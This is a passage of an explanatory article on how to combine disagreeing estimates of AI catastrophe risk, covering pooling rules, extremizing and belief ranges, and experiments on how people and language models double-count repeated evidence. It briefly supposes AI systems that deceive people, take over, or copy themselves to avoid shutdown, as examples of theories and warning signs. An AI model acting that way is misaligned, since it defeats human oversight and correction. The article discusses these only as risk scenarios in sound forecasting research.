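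Linear pooling makes sense if you think one of the two numbers is right but don't know which, with a 60% chance that it is the superforecasters' and a 40% chance that it is yours. Logarithmic pooling makes more sense if both sides have judged the same evidence, each somewhat wrongly, and the best reading lies between theirs. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same articles and reached different conclusions.

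Both rules use weights that sum to one, so they treat the whole group as a single source. If everybody says 20%, the result is 20%, no matter how many people there are or how different their evidence is. The rules differ most when one of the estimates is extreme.

| | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Robins 42.22%, superforecasters 0.88% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| Superforecasters say 0.088% instead | 16.9% | 1.3% |
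| Superforecasters say 0% instead | 16.9% | 0% |
| Robins says 99% instead | 40.1% | 27.0% |

Changing the superforecasters' estimate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand hardly affects the result of the linear rule but greatly lowers that of the logarithmic rule, where a single estimate of zero makes the combined estimate zero. This sensitivity is a serious weakness when people struggle to tell small probabilities apart, as members of the public did in the 2022 tournament's wording experiment.

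Logarithmic pooling has one clear advantage, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. Suppose new evidence arrives, and everybody agrees that it is three times as probable if doom is coming. With logarithmic pooling you get 13.5% whether you pool first and then update, or update both forecasts and then pool. With linear pooling you get 38.7% the first way and 29.0% the second. (Lohn describes the property as meaning that the order in which you combine experts doesn't matter, but the term normally refers to new evidence.)

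The linear rule's two answers differ because its weights stay fixed, and they agree if the new evidence also changes the weights. Robins gave doom a higher probability, so the evidence is less surprising on Robins's view and should raise Robins's weight from 40% to about 55%.

There are reasons for Robins to use either rule. He reasoned that he should defer to the superforecasters almost completely if they were perfectly calibrated, and much less if they were biased. That is uncertainty about whose number to use, which favours the linear rule. But the superforecasters had considered the same arguments, which favours the logarithmic rule. Neither rule corrects for the two numbers being estimates of different events.

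### When to push an average away from the middle

An average can never be more extreme than the most extreme opinion in it, so it can be too moderate when people have different evidence. Suppose ten forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. They all say 60%, so the average is 60%, but someone who knew all ten clues would be at 98%. If they had all found the same clue, 60% would be right.

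The usual fix is extremizing, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above 1 to push the probability towards 0% or 100%. In the example, the factor should be 10 if the clues are all different and 1 if they are all the same. If the clues partly overlap and the sources are equally good, the factor should be the effective number of sources.

Ville Satopää and his co-authors developed a theory of when this is justified. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) explains that earlier models attributed differences between forecasts to measurement error, as if the forecasts were repeated readings from one instrument. Averaging cancels that sort of error well. But people in a forecasting poll often rely on very different sources, and then part of their disagreement is information that averaging loses. On real forecasts, methods that allowed for this did noticeably better than methods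 based on measurement error.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes a case in which all the forecasters reason from the same probability model, but each uses only some of the relevant information. A table of covariances records how much information they share. The best possible combined forecast uses all the information that any of them used.

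Extremizing is a bad idea when forecasters already share the same information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that the average of a team of superforecasters often needs very little or no extremizing, and that forecasters who rated their own expertise more highly also needed less. This makes sense if team members have told each other what they know, and if experts know most of the relevant information. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament spent months discussing AI risk in teams, so there is little reason to push their median of 0.38% for extinction lower.

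A deeper problem with applying this theory to AI risk is that it assumes forecasters with the same information would agree. The two sides in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues still disagreed widely after weeks of exchanging arguments. If they disagree about how to interpret the evidence, their average doesn't need extremizing to account for unshared information.

It also isn't obvious in which direction to adjust the average. Doubling the average log-odds also doubles the log-odds of the shared starting probability. If two forecasters both start at 10% and separate findings bring each to 20%, doubling their average log-odds gives 6%. Doubling only the shift in log-odds from 10% gives the correct 36%. Srinivasan and colleagues note that Neyman and Roughgarden calculated how much to extremize when the starting probability is known, but people don't agree on a starting probability for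 an AI catastrophe.

You need many resolved questions to estimate the factor, and you need the same people to answer them to estimate the covariances. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel can supply both for short-term questions about AI progress. Nobody can supply them for extinction, and the short-term estimates may not apply to it, because people who have separate information about next year's benchmarks may all have the same information about 2100.

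### Asking people what others will say

Another approach is to ask each person for both their own estimate and a prediction of what the crowd will say. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, Palley and Soll (2019) collect both numbers and use a "pivoting" algorithm to infer what is shared and what is new.

Suppose a large crowd estimates how many months a company will take to release a product. They have all read an article with an estimate of 30 months. Each person also has a private clue, and these clues average 10 months. If everyone gives the article and their own clue equal weight, the average estimate is 20 months.

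Each person then predicts the crowd's average, knowing that the others have read the article and using their own estimate as the best guess at the others' private clues. On average they predict 25 months. The actual average is 20, so the private clues must point lower than the article does. Lowering the actual average by twice the 5-month gap gives 10 months, which is the right answer if the errors in the private clues cancel out. If nobody had a private clue, everyone would predict the average exactly and this method would leave it unchanged.

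You have to know how far to move the estimate, and the factor of two is right in this example only because people gave the article half the weight. But with this method, you don't need a history of resolved questions to find the direction in which the private information should shift the estimate.

AI-risk surveys have collected some data of this kind. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted each other's long-term forecasts, but no published analysis appears to have used the answers to separate shared from private information. Such an analysis might not work well, because participants knew their own group's views much better than the other group's. Clarke's survey of whom people defer to gives a different clue about overlap, but only for timelines.

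Written reasons would show the overlap more directly, but they take effort to write. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore propose paying each expert according to how much their report improves a supervisor's forecast. The supervisor must commit to ignoring reports without reasons, because otherwise an expert could earn just as much by giving only a number. The main scheme pays experts only after the outcome is known, which makes it hard to use for forecasts of human extinction. Srinivasan and colleagues also discuss a version for questions without a known answer.

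### Rules that are safe for any correlation

Engineers face this problem when they combine estimates from sensors that may have exchanged data. In 1997 Julier and Uhlmann described a solution called covariance intersection. Bara recommends conservative methods of this kind when dependence is likely but its strength is unknown.

Suppose two stations track a ship. Station A is accurate from north to south, with an error variance of 1, and poor from east to west, with a variance of 9. Station B is the reverse. Precision is one divided by the variance. If the errors were independent, you would add the two precisions in each direction and get a variance of 0.9. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead:

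combined precision = w × precision of A + (1 − w) × precision of B

With w = 0.5, the variance is 1.8 in both directions. This is higher than 0.9 but much lower than 9, and it never overstates the estimate's accuracy, whatever the correlation. This guarantee holds only if no station understates its own errors.

Covariance intersection is less useful for estimating a single number. If two estimates are equally precise, the combined estimate is no more precise than either. If one is more precise, the combined estimate is the same as that one, and the other has no effect. P(doom) is a single number, and forecasters rarely say how large their error might be, so there is usually no basis for setting the weights.

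For bell curves, covariance intersection is logarithmic pooling with weights that sum to one. In that sense, 4.9% is the more cautious of Robins's two possible averages. Caution here means avoiding more certainty than the sources support, rather than assuming that the danger is high.

A forecaster who knows something about the overlap can combine the opinions better. Bara cites a 2026 extension, Overlapping Covariance Intersection, which uses partial knowledge of which sources share information. For example, the forecaster might know that two surveys had nine participants in common, but not how those participants had influenced each other.

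### Working out the range

You can also calculate the answer for every correlation you consider possible and report the range. For two matching reports that are each 70% reliable, the probability that they are right can be anywhere from 70% to 100%. It is 70% if the sources are always wrong together, 84.5% if their errors are independent, and 100% if they are never wrong at the same time.

A range that wide is not much use, so you need to limit the correlations you allow. If you are confident that the correlation between the two sources' errors is between 0.2 and 0.8, the range shrinks to 72–80%. Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin studied such limits. According to *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021), they assume "bounded ambiguity about correlation" and choose the worst case after seeing the forecasts.

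*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* chooses the worst-case correlation before the reports are known, so the same assumption has to cover both reports that agree and reports that disagree. If the choice came afterwards, someone worried about overconfidence could assume that matching reports are copies, but would have to drop that assumption as soon as two reports disagreed.

A range of this kind can replace the 2.76% that Robins first published in 2025. With his arithmetic corrected, the range runs from 3.8%, if his three factors are independent, to 16.6%, if the superforecasters add nothing to his own reading. The range is more informative than any single figure in it, but its limits still depend on somebody's judgement about which overlaps are plausible. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* mentions a related concern, that a worst-case guarantee may fail if the true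 situation lies slightly outside the set allowed for.

### Belief and plausibility

A range can also express ignorance about the evidence. Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides are blank, so at most four can have stars, and the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two represents your ignorance about the three unseen sides. If you had to name one probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

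Lohn suggests describing an opinion about AI risk with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He divides the first number by the sum of the first two to get a probability. A P(doom) of 25% could then come from someone who knows everything they need to know (0.25, 0.75 and 0), or from someone who knows almost nothing (0.001, 0.003 and 0.996) and considers catastrophe 99.7% plausible.

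Even the two sides in the 2023 study might have had the same Belief in catastrophe. Lohn shows that both could have had a Belief of 0.0005 while their probabilities differed by a factor of 250, if the sceptics thought they had much stronger evidence *against* catastrophe. He thinks, though, that the two sides' arguments suggest different levels of Belief.

This distinction would help Robins decide how much to defer to the superforecasters. He should defer a lot if they said 0.88% because they knew of good evidence that AI will be safe, and less if they said it because they give a low number to anything without strong evidence in its favour. Lohn recommends also asking experts to rate separately the strength of the evidence for and against the outcome. He has not yet seen anyone explore Belief and Plausibility for AI risk.

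Combining such opinions again requires an assumption about overlap. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent and how the combination rule handles conflict. Dempster's rule discards the combinations in which one expert is certain of catastrophe and the other is certain of safety, then rescales the rest. Yager's rule treats those combinations as ignorance.

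| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

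*Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (Hummel and Landy, 1986) interprets Dempster's rule in a way that shows where it assumes independence. Each expert is represented by a crowd. In one crowd, 15% of the people are certain of catastrophe and the rest have no idea. In the other, 20% are certain and the rest have no idea. The two crowds are combined by forming every possible committee of two, with one member from each crowd. In 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% of the committees, neither member has any idea. In the other 32%, at least one member is certain, which gives the Belief of 32% in the top row.

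Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 is correct only if the two crowds are independent. If the second expert merely repeats the first expert's 15%, the combined Belief should stay at 15%, but Dempster's rule gives 28%, and after ten identical reports it gives 80%. So admitting ignorance about the subject doesn't prevent double counting. For experts who share evidence, Lohn therefore recommends logarithmic pooling, which would leave the 15% unchanged.

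He also admits that it is an important shortcoming to have several rules that give different and sometimes paradoxical results. People have more practice estimating probabilities than estimating Belief, so Belief estimates could be less accurate. His main aim is to get people to state what they don't know, and a range does that better than a single figure such as 25%.

### Is there a correct number to find?

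All of these methods assume that better information would bring people closer to one right answer. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that this may never happen for AI catastrophe, because people disagree about how it would happen. The essay contrasts this with asteroid prediction, where astronomers may disagree at first about whether an asteroid will hit the Earth but agree on how orbits work, so each new observation brings their estimates closer together.

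Suppose one theory holds that AI systems will eventually deceive us and take over, and another holds that institutions will keep them in check. If both predict equally strongly that nothing terrible will happen this year, a quiet year has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not favor either theory.

People can even draw opposite conclusions from the same news. The essay describes a hypothetical new AI model that finds many unknown security flaws. Someone who expects AI to escape control sees evidence that capabilities are advancing faster than safety, while someone who trusts institutions sees a warning that will prompt regulators to act. Robins drew both kinds of lesson from the same recent incidents.

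The two sides in the 2023 study finished 7.7 doublings of the odds apart. If each news item narrows the gap by a tenth of a doubling, they need 77 items to agree. If 40% of the items widen the gap by the same amount instead, they need about 385. If half or more widen it, there is no reason to expect them to agree.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the related objection that P(doom) has no set of comparable predictions to check it against. When a superforecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is useful because they also give 17% to hundreds of other events, and about 17% of those happen.

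Present evidence can help, so the argument about mechanisms is too strong if it implies otherwise. People on both sides rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and we can test many of those claims long before a catastrophe. For example, a theory that training tends to produce deceptive systems predicts different test results from a theory that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1 only if both theories predict everything we can observe equally well, and the essay mostly assumes that they do.

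Its proposed remedy, which also depends on such evidence, is for rivals to agree in advance on an observable event that would come before a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. The sceptics in the 2023 study had already named one candidate when they said they would take notice if an AI copied itself and avoided shutdown. If the concerned side agreed on what seeing or not seeing this would mean, the same observation would move both sides in the same direction.

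People have to make decisions even if no single probability is correct. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that costs 100. The measure is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. The range from 0.88% to 42.22% extends on both sides of that threshold, but a government must either adopt the measure or not. If it does nothing because the probability is unknowable, it acts as though the risk were below 2%. If it prepares for the worst case in the range, it acts as though the risk were 42%. Both choices implicitly give weights to the ends of the range, so the government may as well state those weights and explain them.

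In this example both averages lead to the same decision, because 4.9% and 17.4% are both above the 2% threshold. If the measure cost 5 units, the threshold would be 10% and the two averages would lead to different decisions. Working out the best decision for a range of probabilities can show whether the exact probability matters. According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom does this in a paper on when to build superintelligence, taking P(doom) as an input and trying values from 1% to 99%.

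## Do people and language models discount repeated information?

Someone has to notice an overlap before any method can correct for it. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people notice overlaps in problems much simpler than AI risk. Other researchers have recently given similar problems to language models, whose performance matters because some forecasters now consult them. Robins, for example, discussed with Claude how far to defer to the superforecasters.

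### Guessing from overlapping numbers

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to guess how many items an imaginary container held. Four equally accurate computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates, and the other saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D.

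In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, and could work out the original estimates from these. For example, 10.5 was the average of A's 12 and B's estimate, so B's estimate must be 9. Someone who simply averages the four numbers shown gets 9.9, because A's estimate is included in all four and so gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

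Everyone knew how the computers produced the numbers and had to pass a test on it before starting. Even so, the groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds, in the direction expected if people counted A too heavily. Enke and Zimmermann scored participants on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means taking the averages at face value. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping numbers and 0.05 among the 47 who saw independent ones. Few people scored near 0.68, because most corrected either almost fully or hardly at all. Those with better school grades and IQ scores tended to do better.

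Tripling the pay made participants spend longer on each problem, but the median with overlapping numbers was still 0.65. Shrinking the problem to two computers and one average lowered the median to 0, although this version was very easy because the average on the screen was already the right answer. When participants saw four messages based on the same two computers, their mean score rose by 0.34, even though the right answer was still on the screen. The extra messages added no new information and required no extra arithmetic.

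Drawing attention to the overlap also helped. Another group saw overlapping and independent numbers in alternating rounds, with instructions that stressed the difference. Their scores on the overlapping rounds were 0.25 lower on average, and the vast majority answered correctly. A hint to think carefully about where the averages came from had a similar effect. Neither change made the arithmetic easier, so Enke and Zimmermann concluded that people mainly struggle to notice the overlap and think it through.

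Practice may not be enough to stop people from double counting. Double counting A makes guesses too sensitive to A's errors, but not too high or too low on average, so the mistake is hard to notice in a few rounds. In the example above, the true number was 10, so the wrong method came closer than the right one. In a related experiment, participants traded assets whose value they had to estimate from overlapping numbers. They learned the true value after every round, but showed little sign of improving.

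The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Two slightly altered versions of the basic experiment gave medians of 0.39 and 0.24, and Enke and Zimmermann cite three studies by other researchers whose results fit correlation neglect less well.

### One expert in four articles

Most repeated claims come in words, without a formula for how much the evidence behind them overlaps. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments on how people react to such claims, each with 240 people in the United States.

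In the first, one group read four invented articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it wouldn't. Each article cited a different expert. A second group read the same articles, except that the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

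The table gives the average rating in the first two groups minus the average in the third. If people counted only the original sources, the last column would be 0.

| Experiment | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, after identifying the sources | +14 | +11 |
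| Japan's economy, only people who had said separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles about a bear at a high school | +23 | +4 |

In the first four rows, one source repeated four times was nearly as persuasive as four different sources. People could usually pick out the cited experts from a list, so they hadn't simply overlooked the repetition.

The fourth row is surprising because these participants had just said that agreement between separate sources was more believable. But it includes only half of that experiment's participants, so the 6-point difference could be a real discount that the experiment was too small to confirm. Yousif and colleagues also found a partial discount in the third experiment after removing the highest and lowest fifths of the answers. The results are therefore consistent with some discounting, though much less than is appropriate when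 the information comes from a single source.

It is sensible to give repetition some weight, because journalists may check an expert's credentials before quoting them. An expert quoted by four journalists may therefore be more credible than one quoted by a single journalist. Yousif and colleagues used student essays in their second experiment to make such checking less likely, but admit that readers could still assume the students had chosen the most persuasive source. Lackey makes the same point about Chad, whose agreement counts as evidence if he checked Beth's answer before copying it. Such vetting would justify giving repetition full weight only if four writers choosing the same expert were as informative as hearing from four different experts, which is hard to believe of student essays.

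People did discount repetition when the question was whether somebody had seen a bear. Four articles about one witness added only 4 points, perhaps because a journalist who wasn't there obviously can't confirm the sighting. But a writer who repeats an economic forecast might also have judged its reasoning. Claims about AI risk are more like economic forecasts, so people may well miss the repetition there too.

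Agreement also persuades people on real questions. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 US adults each judged 60 real-world claims after reading mock social-media posts. The people in the posts either disagreed, agreed independently, or agreed but relied on shared sources. Almost all participants moved towards the consensus.

### Thirty-two reports on one memo

A forecaster working alone can create the same problem by asking a language model the same question many times. Bara measured how overconfident this can make an estimate. As in his simulation, he calculated coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value.

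A small language model read memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one of the three parts of the revenue directly and the other two indirectly, so the model had to calculate the total and sometimes got it wrong. Each memo's figures also differed from the true revenue by a random amount. A separate formula then combined the model's reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, treating the reports as independent.

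Across 300 companies, coverage fell from 94.0% with one report per memo to 26.3% with 32 reports per memo. With 32 reports, the typical error was more than five times as large as the formula implied.

Using a different source for each report removed the problem. Coverage was 40.0% with 16 reports on one memo and 92.7% with 16 reports on 16 different memos. Both cases used the same formula, but its assumption that the reports came from separate sources was true only in the second.

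The failure is therefore in the combining rule, since the model only read the memos. When Bara gave the same reports to a formula that accounted for which ones shared a memo, coverage stayed between 85% and 94%. The experiment doesn't test whether a language model would discount repetition if it had to combine the reports itself.

But the model tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its errors. Going from one report to 32 therefore reduced the typical error only from about 96 to 87, on revenues that averaged about 500. If the misreadings had been independent, the error would have fallen to 52. The memo's error and the repeated misreadings together give the reports a correlation of about 0.81, so by the formula for equally good sources, 32 reports provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

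A formula that allowed for both kinds of error restored coverage to between 94% and 95.3%. Bara tried it only after the simpler correction had fallen short, but he estimated the correlation from separate memos rather than fitting it to the results.

Bara also tested a program that groups reports with similar wording to estimate how many sources they share. Changing only the wording of four reports' explanations raised its estimate by 1.4 sources on average. Increasing the actual number of source memos from one to four raised it by only 0.04. Bara deliberately chose wording unrelated to the source, so real reports may be easier to sort. Still, ten differently worded chatbot answers could all come from the same few essays.

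These results all come from one small model doing arithmetic on artificial memos. A larger model might make fewer mistakes, and nobody knows how strongly its errors about AI risk would correlate across its answers.

### When counting each source once makes an answer worse

Shao and colleagues asked four language models to combine reports themselves in the artificial world described earlier, where two sources issue three reports each. Each model answered 2,976 problems. The prompt gave the starting probability, the accuracy of the reports, the dependence between reports from the same source, and the source of each report.

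With all this information, the two strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct answer in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to sources whose reports agreed. When the later reports only repeated the first, it gave three reports the weight of about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna mostly made the opposite mistake, and in just over half of its answers it gave the starting probability unchanged.

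Shao and colleagues then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. The table covers the 744 problems in which the reports had independent errors. It gives errors in percentage points, calculated as in the earlier table of simple rules.

| Model | Error without the instruction | Error with the instruction | Answers that matched the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
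| Claude Opus 5.5 | under 1 point | 21 points | 744 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | under 1 point | 21 points | 744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 points | 21 points | 727 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 points | 25 points | 165 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction best and became less accurate, while Luna mostly failed to follow it and became more accurate. The rule discards four useful reports out of six, so applying it perfectly to these problems produces an error of 21 points. That is worse than the original estimates from Opus and Sol, which were almost exactly right, but better than Luna's, which were off by 28 points.

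Luna didn't improve by applying the rule properly. In 164 of its 165 matches, the rule's answer was the same as the starting probability, which Luna tended to give anyway. The instruction mainly seems to have made it less likely to stay at the starting probability. Shao and colleagues separate the effects by splitting the average squared error into three parts:

squared error = rule's squared error + squared distance from the rule + cross term

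With probabilities between 0 and 1, Luna's squared error with the instruction is 0.0441 + 0.0341 − 0.0134 = 0.0648. The last term is negative because Luna's departures from the rule's answer tended to be toward the correct one. Without the instruction, its squared error was 0.0789. Measuring obedience alone would have hidden this improvement and made Opus and Sol look like complete successes.

The same instruction can also reduce or increase a model's error, depending on how much the reports overlap. When the later reports were pure repetition, the instruction was exactly right, and it cut Haiku's error from 18 points to 3. It cut the error from 15 points to 11 at a dependence of 0.6, but raised the error from 14 to 16 at 0.3.

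A gentler note explained that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note never made any of the four models noticeably worse, but it helped Haiku much less when the reports were pure repetition, reducing the error only from 18 points to 17.

In an exploratory follow-up with 998 of the problems, the prompt described the dependence in words and left out the exact numbers. Opus matched the original correct answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 before. Some of that drop was unavoidable because the new prompt lacked some of the information needed to calculate the answer.

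### Estimating AI risk without an answer key

Nobody can write a prompt like the original one for AI catastrophe, because we don't know how accurate the experts are or how strongly their errors correlate, and the experts rarely say where they got their views. A forecaster who pastes ten articles into a chatbot and asks for a P(doom) shouldn't expect the precision that Opus and Sol achieved when they had all the numbers.

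No one can measure whether a rule such as "count each group of experts once" makes an estimate of extinction risk better or worse. For cases where the exact probability is unknown, Shao and colleagues suggest scoring answers with and without an instruction on questions whose outcomes are known. A forecaster could do this with past questions about AI benchmarks, but an instruction that improves those forecasts might not improve estimates of extinction risk.

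The human experiments are a reason to expect double counting in AI-risk estimates. People estimating AI risk see far more messages than the four used in the experiments, and many have a common origin. They also can't check the answer directly. But the participants were mostly students and online workers. Experienced forecasters may do better, and none of the experiments measured how often they double count evidence about AI.

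A sensible habit is to write down where each piece of evidence came from before giving it a weight. Such a list would show that the July attack on Hugging Face influenced Coxon's resignation, the employees' letter and the congressman's statement. A chatbot's opinion belongs on the list too. Its sources are the articles in the prompt and the model's training data, which may include the same articles.

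Listing the origins is probably not enough by itself. Yousif and colleagues' participants identified their sources before answering, and the repeated source still added 11 points. Grouping the reports under source headings also barely changed the language models' average error, although the prompt had already labelled each report's source. Enke and Zimmermann had more success by pushing people to think about how the overlap arose. After listing the origins, the forecaster still has to weigh each item given those above it, as the chain rule requires. Striking out every item that shares an origin with an earlier one would repeat the mistake that lost Opus and Sol 21 points.
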